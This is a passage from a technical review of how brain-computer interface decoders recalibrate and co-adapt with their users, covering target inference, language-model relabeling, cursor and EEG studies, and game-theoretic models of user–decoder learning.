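They formalize this with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a quantity that changes over time and that nobody observes directly. Here the hidden quantity is the target, and the evidence is the cursor's position and decoded velocity, with clicks added when they are available. The model estimates the most likely sequence of targets and the probability of each possible target at every moment. The software can then weight each moment by its confidence $w_t$, minimizing

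$$\sum_t w_t \lVert \hat{v}_t - D'u_t \rVert^2.$$

If the model gives one target a probability of 0.9 early in a movement and 0.3 while the cursor wanders, the wandering contributes less to the refit. This weighting doesn't help when the model gives the wrong target a high probability. For example, a user who moves smoothly toward the corner to avoid an obstacle in the middle of the screen would look just like a user who wants the corner.

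T5 controlled a cursor for a month with this method and no supervised retraining, and the method outperformed a competing one that needs no targets. Wilson and colleagues also applied it to recordings of another participant, T11, checking email and browsing the internet. It performed well there too, but they ran that analysis after the recording, so T11 never used a decoder retrained on the method's estimates.

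### Labels from the signals alone

Some methods avoid guessing the target. The most modest, in *Adaptive Offset Correction for Intracortical Brain Computer Interfaces* (2014), updates a decoder's offset terms, which corrects baseline shifts but not changes in tuning. An offset correction based on recent average activity could also introduce errors. If someone scrolled down for ten minutes, the software might treat the downward commands as a baseline shift and start pushing the cursor up.

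Alignment methods find the main shared patterns of neural activity on an old day and a new one, then rotate the new patterns to match the old ones so that the old decoder works again. This relies on the patterns keeping the same structure even when individual channels change.

In T5's recordings, Wilson and colleagues found that alignment worked about as well as target inference for updating a decoder from one session to another. Both failed when the two sessions were far apart, so the decoder had to be recalibrated repeatedly, each time starting from the last result. When they simulated this over two months, the alignment method they tested accumulated errors until the decoder stopped working, but target inference remained effective.

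Small errors could do this by adding up. If each alignment is off by 3° in the same direction, the decoder is off by 90° after 30 sessions, and an attempt to go right moves the cursor straight up or down. A label from a target avoids this because the target has a definite place on the screen. If the user keeps landing above the buttons, the software can detect the error and correct it, whatever happened in earlier sessions.

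Gürel and Mehring use the user's effort instead. When a decoder is badly matched to its user, the user has to keep making corrections, so the control signals become larger and more variable. Gürel and Mehring therefore add up the squared signals over a recent period,

$$J = \sum_t u_t^{\mathsf T}u_t,$$

and look for decoder settings that keep $J$ low. The algorithm occasionally tries random settings, records how hard the user works with them, and otherwise uses the settings that it expects to cost the least effort.

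In Gürel and Mehring's simulations, a decoder trained this way started with no knowledge of the user and ended with nearly 100% of targets hit, though the cursor's path was jerkier than with known targets. But they programmed their simulated users to minimize a combination of distance from the target and effort, so effort was bound to be informative. A real person who has given up also produces small signals, which the algorithm could wrongly treat as satisfaction. Real users also might not tolerate the random trials.

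The brain also reacts when people notice an error, and EEG can detect this reaction. The signal is appealing because it comes from the user, the only person who knows what they wanted. But it may show only that the last movement was wrong, not which movement would have been right, so the decoder has to learn by trial and error. False alarms would make the decoder abandon good settings, and a user's reaction to their own mistake could count against a decoder that did exactly what they asked.

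### Language models as a source of labels

For text, the software can use knowledge of the language. In *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Fan, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), the participant T5 attempted to write sentences by hand while a neural network turned his brain activity into letter probabilities. A language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is, converted these probabilities into words. When T5 finished a sentence, a larger language model, GPT2-XL, chose among the best candidate sentences.

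The software then treated the corrected sentence as what T5 had meant and retrained the neural network to produce it. If the network output "the cat sst" and the language models changed this to "the cat sat", the signals behind the second "s" became an example of an "a". The software trained the network on a mixture of new and old sentences to keep what it had learned, and added artificial noise to the recordings to prepare it for further drift. Retraining took about nine seconds after each sentence, and T5 took about 36 seconds to write one.

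T5 used the system in 15 sessions over 403 days. The average word error rate was 6.16% with retraining and 26.51% with a frozen decoder. Practice can't explain much of this gap, although T5 usually used the frozen decoder earlier in the session and may have been slightly more experienced by the time he used the adaptive one. When Fan and colleagues compared the methods on the same recordings, the error rates were 3.68% with retraining and 23.15% without. Retraining on the true sentences lowered the error rate only to 2.05%. About ten sentences were enough to recover most of the accuracy lost to drift.

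Most of this success depended on the language models. When the network learned from its own uncorrected output, its letter error rate was 19.22%, compared with 4.80% when it learned from corrected labels. This is a practical case of the refit that returns the original decoder. The one alignment method that Fan and colleagues tried didn't help either, leaving the word error rate at 23.03%. They suggest that patterns of activity are harder to match across days for handwriting because it involves more independent patterns than moving a cursor.

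These labels are biased towards likely sentences. If the user writes "call Marla" and the language model changes it to "call Maria", the software retrains the network to read an attempted "l" as an "i", and the mistake is hard for anyone else to spot. T5's system had a vocabulary of 130,000 words, so an unusual surname or a private joke outside that list would presumably get a wrong label every time.

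Fan and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly replacing, inserting and deleting letters in the true sentences. The retrained network's errors grew more slowly than the errors in the labels, and more slowly still after a language model corrected its output. This is encouraging, but random errors partly cancel out, whereas a language model may make the same substitution whenever the user writes the same name. T5 was also copying sentences from a standard collection of English text, and the language model would probably make more errors with people writing about their own lives.

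Fan and colleagues expect their method to work with any decoder that turns neural activity into text, including speech decoders, though they tested it only with handwriting. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that fluent sentences from a speech BCI can mask poor neural decoding, and that a plausible but unintended word may be more dangerous than an obvious mistake. They want interfaces to let users correct and undo output quickly, and to withhold output when the evidence is weak. These safeguards would also improve retraining, since a corrected word is a much better label than a guess, and a decoder that withholds a doubtful word can exclude it from the training data.

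### How long the gains last

The month-long study with T5, reported in 2025, is the best recent evidence that a cursor decoder can recalibrate itself in live use. The handwriting experiment lasted much longer, but T5 wrote only about once a month, with researchers present. Text decoding may cope better with long gaps than cursor control, because a language model can reconstruct a sentence from fairly poor input. The handwriting decoder also started with data from 21 sessions, which would have exposed it to many forms of drift before the test began.

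The independent home use reported in 2026 lasted 19 months, longer than either of these experiments, but we can't tell from the total hours how much decoder updates, good electrodes and the user's practice each contributed. Khajehnejad and colleagues cite a speech BCI that accurately decoded a large vocabulary for a person with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis with only brief daily calibration, and they see long-term stability as the emerging bottleneck.

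These results come from very few people, and T5 took part in both of the main experiments. They make a good case that software can correct drift without interrupting the user, but they don't yet show how often this correction would fail in a larger group, or whether a self-calibrating decoder could work for years without intervention.

### Updates that undo the user's learning

The main objection is that a decoder can adapt too fast for its user. Carmena calls this a "moving-target" problem, because the brain is trying to learn a mapping that keeps changing. A user who has learned to correct for a pull to the left will overshoot to the right if an update removes the pull.

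Supporters of adaptation reply that the decoder can be updated sparingly. According to Dadarlat and colleagues, occasional adaptation produces signs of skill similar to those seen with a fixed decoder, even when the recorded signals drift gradually, whereas complete daily refitting does not. Carmena suggests adapting the decoder until the user performs reasonably well, then keeping it fixed for a long period of practice. *Distinct neural representations during a brain-machine interface and manual reaching task* describes a similar plan with one monkey, in which SmoothBatch adapted the decoder before it was fixed. Gilja and colleagues, who aimed for good control within a single session, also thought that keeping the decoder consistent from day to day might improve on their results.

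Engineers can also limit which parts of the decoder change. T5's handwriting decoder had a separate input layer for each day, followed by a network shared across days. When Fan and colleagues retrained only the input layer, the letter error rate was 7.00%, about two percentage points higher than when they retrained everything. A simple transformation of the signals therefore seems able to undo much of the drift. An input layer can learn this transformation, with much the same effect as T18's daily recalibration.

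The drawback of a long half-life is that the decoder responds slowly when an electrode array suddenly shifts. One compromise is to update different settings at different speeds. Wilson and colleagues note that average firing rates can change within minutes, while neurons' directional preferences often change over days. The decoder could therefore correct offsets quickly and change directional weights slowly, which would preserve most of what the user has learned.

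Even a cautious decoder can fail to correct an error that the user has learned to compensate for. Suppose the cursor pulls to the left and the user always aims a little to the right. The cursor now travels straight to the target, so ReFIT's rule leaves every velocity unchanged, and refitting the decoder preserves the pull. This protects a skill if the compensation has become effortless, but if it is tiring, the user has to keep making it because the software can't detect the effort from the cursor's path.

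## The case for training user and decoder together

Supporters of co-adaptation want to divide the learning between user and decoder much as Carmena suggests, updating the decoder often for a beginner and less often once the user has reasonable control. The early updates make it easy to start, and practice then turns that control into a lasting skill.

In *The Cybathlon BCI race*, Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues (2018) call training the user and decoder together "mutual learning". The user has to learn to produce distinct brain patterns for different mental tasks, while the software has to find those patterns and follow them as they change. Perdikis and colleagues think researchers have neglected the user's learning, and they note that more than half of published BCI work is about signal processing and machine learning.

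The view that user and decoder should be trained together is popular but hard to test. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) points out that when both adapt and performance improves, they may still be doing no better than if only one of them had learned.

### Neurons that change their tuning

*Direct cortical control of 3D neuroprosthetic devices* (Taylor, Tillery and Schwartz, 2002) reported an early demonstration with monkeys. The animals moved a cursor to targets in a three-dimensional virtual environment, using about 18 neurons in the motor and premotor cortex. Each neuron had a preferred direction, which the decoder weighted more heavily the faster the neuron fired. The decoder then added the weighted directions to get the cursor's movement.

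The decoder works only if it has the right preferred direction for each neuron. Earlier researchers had assumed that these directions stayed fixed, but Taylor and colleagues found that tuning changed when the monkeys used the neurons to control a cursor they could see. If a neuron that used to fire for rightward movements now fires for upward ones, a decoder that still uses the old direction pushes the cursor right whenever the monkey wants to move it up.

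Taylor and colleagues therefore used algorithms that tracked the changes. *Commande corticale directe de dispositifs neuroprothésiques en 3D* (2004), a patent application for a method of this kind, describes software that adjusts the weights over a series of closed-loop tests to emphasize activity that moves the object as desired. With tracking, the monkeys made long sequences of movements using far fewer neurons than expected. Daily practice made the movements more accurate and improved the neurons' directional tuning.

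The better tuning suggests that the monkeys learned something, but Lebedev's objection applies here too, because a neuron's apparent tuning depends partly on the decoder, and this decoder was changing. The main comparison, between open-loop and closed-loop control, can't separate the benefit of the tracking algorithm from that of letting the monkeys see the cursor.

The training did carry over to another device. In *The general utility of a neuroprosthetic device under direct cortical control*, Helms Tillery, Taylor and Schwartz used the same signal processing to let an animal with extensive cursor training control a robotic arm.

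### Skill that survives occasional updates

Ganguly and Carmena found that refitting the decoder every day made performance less consistent. In *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation Shapes Neural Plasticity for Skillful Neuroprosthetic Control*, Orsborn, Moorman and colleagues (2014) tested whether monkeys could develop a lasting skill with gentler changes to the decoder. The researchers adapted it to improve initial performance and to compensate for changes in the neural recordings.

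Orsborn and colleagues report that the monkeys improved, retained their skill and became less prone to interference from the brain networks that control natural movement. This interference is a practical problem because neurons in the motor cortex also help move the arm, so moving the arm can disturb the cursor. The timing of neural activation also changed with learning.

The decoder's updates probably account for much of the early improvement, since that was one of their purposes. The resistance to interference seems to come more from the monkeys, because the updates weren't meant to produce it. The later improvement in performance could have come from either, and Merel and colleagues cite this experiment as a case where it may not be clear which was responsible. To find out, researchers would have to give animals the same amount of practice with and without updates.

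### Two pilots in a virtual race

Many EEG users struggle to produce a usable signal. In *A Human-Machine Joint Learning Framework to Boost Endogenous BCI Training*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2023) put the share of people who can't learn to control a BCI at 15–30% or more. In 2011, Vidaurre and colleagues tried co-adaptive training with people who had failed with standard EEG training. When someone succeeds after an earlier failure, it is hard to tell whether they learned a new skill or already had usable signals that the first decoder missed.

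Perdikis and colleagues offer much more detailed evidence about what users learn. They trained two men with tetraplegia, P1 and P2, for the BCI race at the 2016 Cybathlon, a competition for people who use assistive technology. Each pilot controlled a running figure in a video game by imagining movements of both hands or both feet, which changes the EEG rhythms over the motor cortex. The pilot had to make the figure spin, jump or slide on coloured parts of the track and send no command on the white parts. The race would take 54 seconds with perfect control, 162 with no commands and 240 with constant errors.

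| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean race time, first four racing sessions | 139.2 s | 145.9 s |
| Mean race time, last four racing sessions | 116.5 s | 117.9 s |
| Correct commands, first four sessions | 53.8% | 81.9% |
| Correct commands, last four sessions | 93.8% | 96.8% |
| Competition qualifier | 90 s | 123 s |
| Competition final | 190 s | 125 s |

P2 won the gold medal, and P1 set the competition record in the qualifier before finishing fourth in the final.

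The team recalibrated each pilot's decoder only twice over several months. They trained possible replacements after every session but discarded most of them because simulations showed that they would perform about the same as the decoder already in use. Frequent retraining therefore can't explain the steady improvement.

Perdikis and colleagues also found direct evidence that the pilots' signals changed. They measured how well the EEG separated the two kinds of imagery, using a score that rises when the average signals move further apart relative to their spread and that doesn't depend on the decoder's output. The score rose gradually in both pilots and kept rising after the last recalibration. If a pilot had just found a better mental strategy, the score would more likely have jumped suddenly.

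As P1 learned, the team also changed how he made the figure slide, at his suggestion. At one stage it slid after a period without commands, and later it slid when he sent two different commands in quick succession. His median time on the sliding sections fell from 12.4 seconds to 5.1.

P1's last ten races with the old method averaged 130.1 seconds, and his first ten with the new one averaged 112.4. He was alternating between the two methods at the time, so learning probably explains little of the difference. This 17.7-second gap is large compared with his total improvement of 22.7 seconds. Across all his races with each method, the gap was only 8.3 seconds, so the true effect is uncertain. Still, the game's controls may well account for a good part of P1's gain.

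The separability of the EEG also explains only some of the variation in race times. Its correlation with race time was −0.39 for P1 and −0.29 for P2, which when squared gives about 15% and 8% of the variation from race to race. These percentages don't measure the user's share of the improvement, but they are low enough that other causes could have contributed substantially.

Perdikis and colleagues had no control group. They argue that the competing teams can serve as one, because the six that answered a questionnaire had focused on machine learning and put little effort into user training. This is weak evidence, since the teams also had different pilots. In earlier work by Perdikis and colleagues, a very similar training method had left many users unable to control the interface. The researchers suspect that those users had too little practice and would have done better if they had trained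 with the real application.

The final also complicates the claim that user learning makes control robust. The EEG pattern for P1's hand imagery disappeared during the race, and his time of 190 seconds was slower than if he had sent no commands. But P2's times became more consistent with training. *Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training* reports that another long-trained pilot won the BCI race at the 2019 and 2020 Cybathlon events, so P2's victory was not an isolated case.

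### Why the best fixed decoder is hard to beat

Merel and colleagues argue that, in theory, co-adaptation has no advantage over a well-chosen fixed decoder. Let $L(E, D)$ be the cost of using encoder $E$ with decoder $D$, including both error and effort. Suppose co-adaptation ends with the pair $(E_c, D_c)$. An engineer who knew this in advance could install $D_c$ on the first day and let the user learn $E_c$. The best fixed decoder, $D^*$, must be at least as good as $D_c$, so

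$$\min_E L(E, D^*) \;\le\; \min_E L(E, D_c) \;\le\; L(E_c, D_c).$$

A one-dimensional example shows how this works. Let the cost be

$$L(E, D) = (DE - 1)^2 + 0.25D^2 + 0.04E^2.$$

The first term is the error in the cursor's velocity, the second is the noise the decoder passes to the cursor, and the third is a penalty on the user's effort.

The best decoder for a beginner with $E = 0.5$ is $D = 1$, which gives a cost of 0.51. If the decoder then stays at 1, the user's best response is to raise $E$ to about 0.96, which lowers the cost to 0.29. If the decoder instead keeps refitting while the user keeps learning, $E$ climbs towards 1.5 and $D$ falls towards 0.6. The cost approaches 0.19 because, with a stronger signal, the decoder can amplify the noise less. But an engineer could have calculated $D = 0.6$ at the outset and fixed the decoder there, and a user who learned $E = 1.5$ would have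 reached the same cost without any decoder updates.

To prove the theorem, Merel and colleagues assume that the user's encoder is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the decoder is a Kalman filter, which combines the latest signal with a prediction from the previous estimate. They also assume that the engineer knows the properties of the noise and how the intended movement tends to change over time. Finally, they assume that the user knows the goal is to minimize the squared error, is motivated to do so and can learn the best encoder. A penalty on unusual neural activity rules out encoders that would be too hard to learn.

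The theorem also applies only to the end of learning. In the example, the beginner's cursor moves at 50% of the intended speed with $D = 1$ but at only 30% with $D = 0.6$, and someone who finds the first hour discouraging may never reach the optimum. The theorem also doesn't account for drift.

Merel and colleagues tested precomputed decoders on four people. A camera tracked their body movements, and software turned these into six noisy artificial neural signals. The most natural movements often produced the noisiest signals. In one condition, the participants did best by moving a hand up and down to send the cursor left and right.

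In nearly every case, participants hit more targets with the precomputed decoder than with one fitted to their natural movements. The exceptions were two people whose natural movements happened to produce a clear signal in one condition. These participants all used the precomputed decoder second, so they had more practice by then, but two additional participants who alternated between the decoders also did better with the precomputed one.

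The experiment shows that people can learn an unnatural decoder in a few minutes when it gives them a cleaner signal. It doesn't test the theorem's main claim, because no participant used a decoder that adapted along with them. The simulated signals were also designed to meet the theory's assumptions, and controlling a cursor in one dimension is easier than most real BCI tasks.

### When co-adaptation can win

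*Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (Rabadi, 2016) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that co-adaptation can outperform a fixed decoder. Its assumptions are broader in some ways. The outputs must come from a countable set, such as the keys on a keyboard, and changing one output must have only a limited effect on the total loss. The decoder doesn't need information about what the user intended or how the user measures success.

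Rabadi's theorem says that co-adaptation wins with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t + \ell M_T\sqrt{2T \ln\frac{2}{\delta}} \;<\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t.$$

The first sum is the loss that the co-adapting pair actually incurs over $T$ steps. The sum on the right is the smallest loss to expect from a user learning with the fixed decoder. The middle term is a safety margin that grows with $\ell$, the most that changing one output can affect the loss, and with $M_T$, which measures how strongly later outputs depend on earlier ones.

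Suppose a user makes 1,000 independent selections and each error adds 1 to the loss, so $\ell$ and $M_T$ are both 1. For 95% confidence, the margin is about 86 errors. If the user would make at least 200 errors with the fixed decoder, the co-adapting pair has to make fewer than 114. Real selections probably depend on one another, which would make the margin larger.

The two theorems are compatible because they compare co-adaptation with different fixed decoders. Merel and colleagues use the best possible one, while Rabadi uses whichever one the engineer has. In the one-dimensional example, co-adaptation reaches a cost of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for the decoder fixed at $D = 1$ and 0.19 for the one fixed at $D = 0.6$. Rabadi's condition can't hold against the best fixed decoder when the assumptions of Merel and colleagues are true.

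Rabadi's result is also less informative than it first appears. The claim is that co-adaptation is better if its loss is lower by a sufficient margin, and Rabadi acknowledges that engineers generally can't calculate the loss they would need for the comparison. The proof also seems to have a gap, because it applies a bound that holds for any one user strategy to the best of all possible strategies without the further argument this needs.

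In practice, the dispute is about whether engineers can find the best fixed decoder in advance. To do so, they would need to know the user's noise, goals and limits, and these would have to stay the same. Merel and colleagues reply that anyone designing an adaptive decoder makes similar assumptions without stating them. This is a fair point, although an adaptive decoder, unlike a fixed one, can recover from some wrong assumptions by updating.

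### How fast each side should learn

De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, simulated the effects of different learning rates. A body-machine interface turns a person's posture into commands. In the simulations, eight upper-body signals controlled a cursor in two dimensions, which meant that much of the user's movement could have no effect on it.

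The simulated user gradually favours movements that have a large effect. For a movement $q$ and an interface $B$, the reward is the share of the movement's power that reaches the cursor:

$$r = \frac{\lVert Bq \rVert^2}{\lVert q \rVert^2}.$$

If a movement is $(3, 4)$ and only its first component moves the cursor, the reward is $9/25$, or 0.36. The interface, which has no information about targets, shifts towards the directions in which the user moves most.

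De Santis tried 20 learning rates for the user and 20 for the interface, and ran each of the 400 combinations 20 times. The results depended on the angle between the user's main directions of movement and the directions the interface used. With equal learning rates, the angle ended at about 0.9° on average. Across all combinations it averaged 11.5°, compared with at least 40° when only the user learned. The worst combinations paired a fast interface with a very slow user, or a very fast user with a slow interface. An interface that adapted too quickly also made the pair unstable.

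This measure favors adaptive interfaces, because an interface that follows the user will reduce the angle between them even if the user has learned nothing useful. The simulated users generally changed more with an adaptive interface than with a fixed one, so the interface alone didn't account for the smaller angle. But De Santis measured how efficiently users' movements translated into cursor movement, and a user could do this efficiently and still miss the target.

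The finding that equal learning rates work best also conflicts with earlier work on a myoelectric interface, in which unequal rates were more likely to lead to stability. The tasks may explain the difference. In reaching tasks, two learners correcting the same error can overshoot together, whereas De Santis's user and interface don't try to correct a task error.

De Santis recommends an interface learning rate of about 0.001 as a cautious choice. At the body sensors' 50 samples per second, this gives the interface a memory of roughly 20 seconds. This rate won't transfer to a BCI with a different sampling rate or a user who learns over days. The more general advice is to choose a slower rate when the user's learning rate is unknown, because an interface that learns too slowly wastes time, but one that learns too fast can stop the user from learning.

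### Building on earlier sessions

In *Fine-Tuning Strategies for Continual Online EEG Motor Imagery Decoding* (2025), Wimpff, Aristimunha and colleagues compared schedules for updating a decoder, using recordings of 61 people over 7 to 11 sessions. The participants had imagined hand movements to move a cursor left or right, or up or down. Wimpff and colleagues first trained a general decoder on other people's data, then adapted it to each person using only sessions before the one they were testing.

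They varied whether each update used data from the last session or from all earlier ones, and whether it started from the general decoder or the person's latest one.

| Data for the update | Starting point | Left/right accuracy | Up/down accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last session | General decoder | 75.1% | 77.1% |
| Last session | Person's latest decoder | 76.9% | 79.1% |
| All earlier sessions | General decoder | 77.2% | 78.8% |
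| All earlier sessions | Person's latest decoder | 78.8% | 79.8% |

Without any personal training, the general decoder was 74.0% accurate for left/right and 75.2% for up/down. Building on everything the decoder had learned about a person worked best. A single session seems to be a poor basis for personal training, perhaps because the person is tired or distracted that day. Using the last four sessions was almost as good as using all of them, and would save memory and time.

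The gains from choosing a better schedule were small compared with the differences between people, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. A simpler correction, which adjusted for overall shifts in the signals as they arrived, helped more. It needed no labels and did not change the boundary between commands. When Wimpff and colleagues switched off this correction, the general decoder's accuracy fell to 57.9% and 59.9%.

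The general decoder's accuracy also rose over the sessions, even though its boundary stayed the same. Wimpff and colleagues attribute this to users producing more distinct patterns. But the users had practised with a different decoder during the recordings and never saw the new decoders' output. The study can therefore show which updates fit existing signals, but not how people would have reacted to them. Wimpff and colleagues expect even larger gains in live use, but users might find some updates disruptive.

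### Feedback about the user's own skill

When a cursor goes the wrong way, the user can't tell from its movement whether the brain signal was poor or the decoder misread a good one. Some researchers therefore want to give users separate feedback on their signals.

Wang and colleagues did this with two on-screen instructions. They told the user to "copy" a signal on the next attempt if the decoder could clearly distinguish it, and to try something "new" if it could not. The software also gave clear signals more weight when it retrained the decoder. Machine learning methods often do the opposite and concentrate on difficult examples. Wang and colleagues argue that a person, unlike a fixed dataset, can learn to produce better examples.

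Their model shows why both instructions could help. Suppose a good signal follows another good one 80% of the time, and a poor signal follows another poor one 60% of the time. In the long run, two-thirds of the signals will be good. If the "new" instruction cuts the chance of repeating a poor signal to 40%, the share of good signals rises to 75%.

In experiments with 18 healthy people, average accuracy was 74.5% with this method and 69.1% with ordinary co-adaptation. The method changed both the feedback and the retraining, so it is unclear how much of the 5.4-point gain came from the users. An early decoder may also reward the few patterns it recognizes and discourage others that could have worked better with more training.

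Peterson, Spagnolo and colleagues (2025) propose a more gradual measure in *Towards subject-centered co-adaptive brain-computer interfaces based on backward optimal transport*. Their method transforms new signals to suit the existing decoder, as the alignment methods for implanted arrays do. The amount of transformation each attempt needs indicates how well the user is doing. In real and simulated data, this amount correlated with other measures of how distinct the user's EEG patterns were.

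The method requires knowing which movement the user was asked to imagine, so it suits training better than everyday use. A valid measure also isn't necessarily useful feedback, since users may not know how to improve a low score.

### Which schedules the results favour

The findings support updating the decoder often at the start, when the user has little control and few habits to disrupt. If engineers can estimate the noise in a person's signals, they should also consider what signals that person could learn to produce with practice. A decoder fitted only to a beginner's natural signals may encourage the beginner to keep using them, even when other signals would be clearer.

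Once control is good enough to practise with, there is less reason to change the decoder during a session. Software can still correct overall shifts in the signal, a correction that gave Wimpff and colleagues their largest gain. Between sessions, engineers can retrain the latest version of the decoder on data from several earlier sessions. They can then test each new version on recorded data and install it only if it is clearly better, as Perdikis and colleagues did.

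This schedule combines results from EEG recordings, simulations and small experiments, but none of that work compared all the schedule's parts in live use. The right timing probably also differs between people. P1 and P2 needed months of practice, while the participants in the camera experiment learned their decoders in minutes.

No schedule would have solved P1's problem in the final. Once the pattern for his hand imagery disappeared, a faster decoder would have had no hand signal to adapt to, and training the next decoder on data from that race could have made it worse.

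## The case for designing the interaction as a game

A training schedule determines when the decoder changes, but not the settings the user and decoder eventually reach. Madduri and colleagues argue that designers should work out those settings in advance, because each side's best setting depends on the other's. For example, if the decoder is very sensitive, the user can control it with weak signals.

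Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. To apply it to an interface, a designer specifies the objective functions that the user and the decoder each minimize, predicts the behavior they will settle into, and adjusts the decoder to improve that behavior. The user and decoder don't have to be rivals. Madduri and colleagues, for example, assume that the machine is there to help.

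The usual prediction is that the user and decoder will settle at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own setting. People seem to do this in physical tasks. *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) describes two movement games in which worse outcomes required more physical effort. Pairs of players mostly settled at the Nash equilibrium, although they learned about each other only through the effort they had to make. When one person played both sides, the cooperative solution was more common. A user and a decoder are more like two players than one, so they might miss a solution that would suit the user better.

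### One signal and two costs

The simplest version of the game has one signal and one direction of movement. Let the error in the cursor's movement be $e = aDE - b$, where $a$ is the size of the task information the user responds to and $b$ is the movement the task requires. The costs of the user and the decoder are

$$c_E = (aDE - b)^2 + \lambda_E E^2, \qquad c_D = (aDE - b)^2 + \lambda_D D^2.$$

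In the game, the user and the decoder each minimize the error plus a penalty on their own effort. The user's effort is the strength of the signals, and the decoder's is the size of its parameters. Engineers choose the weight on the decoder's penalty, $\lambda_D$, but the weight on the user's, $\lambda_E$, depends on how much the user minds the effort, and nobody knows it in advance.

At a resting point, neither side can gain from a small change, so both slopes are zero:

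$$aD(aDE - b) + \lambda_E E = 0, \qquad aE(aDE - b) + \lambda_D D = 0.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $E$ and the second by $D$ gives both the same first term. Therefore $\lambda_E E^2 = \lambda_D D^2$, and if $E$ and $D$ are positive,

$$\frac{E}{D} = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_D}{\lambda_E}}, \qquad DE = \frac{b}{a} - \frac{\sqrt{\lambda_E\lambda_D}}{a^2}.$$

The first formula shows how the pair divides the work, and the second shows how well the cursor moves. Let $a = b = 1$, so that perfect control means $DE = 1$, and keep the user's penalty at 0.04. The values below are calculated from the model, not measured in people.

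| Decoder's penalty | Decoder $D$ | User $E$ | Product $DE$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.16 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 6.25 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the decoder's penalty rises from 0.04 to 0.16, the user has to produce signals that are 38% stronger, but the cursor's movement falls only from 96% to 92% of what the task requires. Someone who judged the interface by the cursor's movement alone would hardly notice that the user was working harder.

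This works only up to a point. The user's effort peaks when the cursor makes half the required movement. At higher decoder penalties, more effort achieves too little to be worthwhile, and at a penalty of 25 the user and decoder both stop contributing. For a user who is more averse to effort, both limits occur at lower penalties. With $\lambda_E = 0.25$, effort peaks at a decoder penalty of 1, and both stop contributing at 4.

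The penalties also help determine where the pair settles. Without them, every combination with $DE = 1$ would be a resting point, and noise could push the pair from one to another. This is why Madduri includes a penalty in the decoder's cost.

Merel and colleagues argue that the best fixed decoder is hard to beat, and their argument applies to this game too. An engineer who knew both penalties could fix the decoder at 0.68 from the start, and the user's best response would still be 1.36. But the engineer can choose whether to raise or lower the ratio $E/D$ without knowing $\lambda_E$, because quadrupling the decoder's penalty doubles the ratio for any user who doesn't give up. The decoder can then find the exact settings by adapting.

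### How fast the two sides can learn

A good resting point is useful only if the pair can reach it. Madduri models learning as gradient descent, in which each side repeatedly moves its setting a little in the direction that lowers its own cost:

$$E_{\text{new}} = E - \alpha_E\frac{\partial c_E}{\partial E}, \qquad D_{\text{new}} = D - \alpha_D\frac{\partial c_D}{\partial D}.$$

Here $\alpha_E$ and $\alpha_D$ are the learning rates. With $a = b = 1$ and both penalties at 0.04, a pair that starts near the resting point and has learning rates below 1 will settle there only if

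$$\alpha_E + \alpha_D < 1 + 0.15\,\alpha_E\alpha_D.$$

By this arithmetic, a user with a learning rate of 0.05 can tolerate a decoder rate of up to about 0.96, but a user with a rate of 0.5 can tolerate only about 0.54. Above the limit, the user and decoder keep overshooting together, first in one direction and then in the other. A decoder rate of 0.8 would work for the slow learner but fail for the fast one, so engineers can't choose a safe rate by looking at the decoder alone.

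Madduri's worked example gives a simpler rule, that each rate must be between 0 and 1. It uses penalties of 0.5, at which a small change on one side happens not to affect the slope on the other. But with these penalties, the cursor makes only half the required movement. When the penalties are low enough for good control, the limit on each rate depends on the other rate.

The cursor may also settle long before the division of work does. Suppose both rates are 0.1 and both penalties are 0.04. Near the resting point, each step removes about 38% of the error in the product $DE$ but only 1.6% of the imbalance between $E$ and $D$. Half of the cursor's excess error is gone within two steps, but halving the imbalance takes 43. Someone who stopped measuring when the cursor looked steady could miss most of the change in the user's effort.

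The model assumes that the user can tell which way to change, perhaps by trial and error. In Madduri's simulations, each side made small random changes and adapted using only their effect on its own cost. Over 100 runs, the pairs approached the predicted resting point. In another simulation, with ten channels and penalties of 0.25, the cursor settled at 75% of the distance to the target, as the formula predicts. Madduri acknowledges that it is debatable whether the brain learns this way. The model also leaves out slower learning, such as consolidating a skill over several days.

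Müller and colleagues tested a related model in 2017. According to Madduri, they treated the person and the machine as two linear systems minimizing a shared error, each estimating the other's settings. People then followed a target in one dimension with a computer mouse and performed best when the decoder's learning rate was within a limited range. A mouse gives a much cleaner signal than muscles or neurons, so the result supports the idea of a range but probably not any particular value for a BCI.

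### Who moves first

Where the user and decoder settle can also depend on whether one anticipates the other's response. In a Stackelberg game, a leader chooses a setting knowing how the follower will respond. Madduri and colleagues use these roles to classify earlier proposals. They treat the fixed decoder of Merel and colleagues as a leader, because Merel and colleagues choose it in anticipation of what the user will learn, and most adaptive decoders as followers.

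Which side leads can make a large difference even when both have the same penalty. With penalties of 0.04, the Nash equilibrium is $D = E = 0.98$, and each side has a cost of 0.040. If the decoder leads, the model gives $D \approx 0.63$ and $E \approx 1.45$. The decoder's cost falls to 0.024, and the user's rises to 0.093. If the user leads, the numbers are reversed. A decoder that lowers its own cost by leading therefore shifts work onto the user, so designers need to include the user's effort in a leading decoder's objective.

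Madduri and colleagues link the order of play to the ratio of the learning rates. But in the one-signal model, changing the learning rates alone doesn't move the resting point. To lead, the decoder would have to try a setting, give the user time to adjust, and judge the setting by the result. Madduri suggests a decoder could follow at first, so beginners gain control quickly and stay engaged, then lead later to guide them towards better strategies.

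### Controlling a cursor with the forearm

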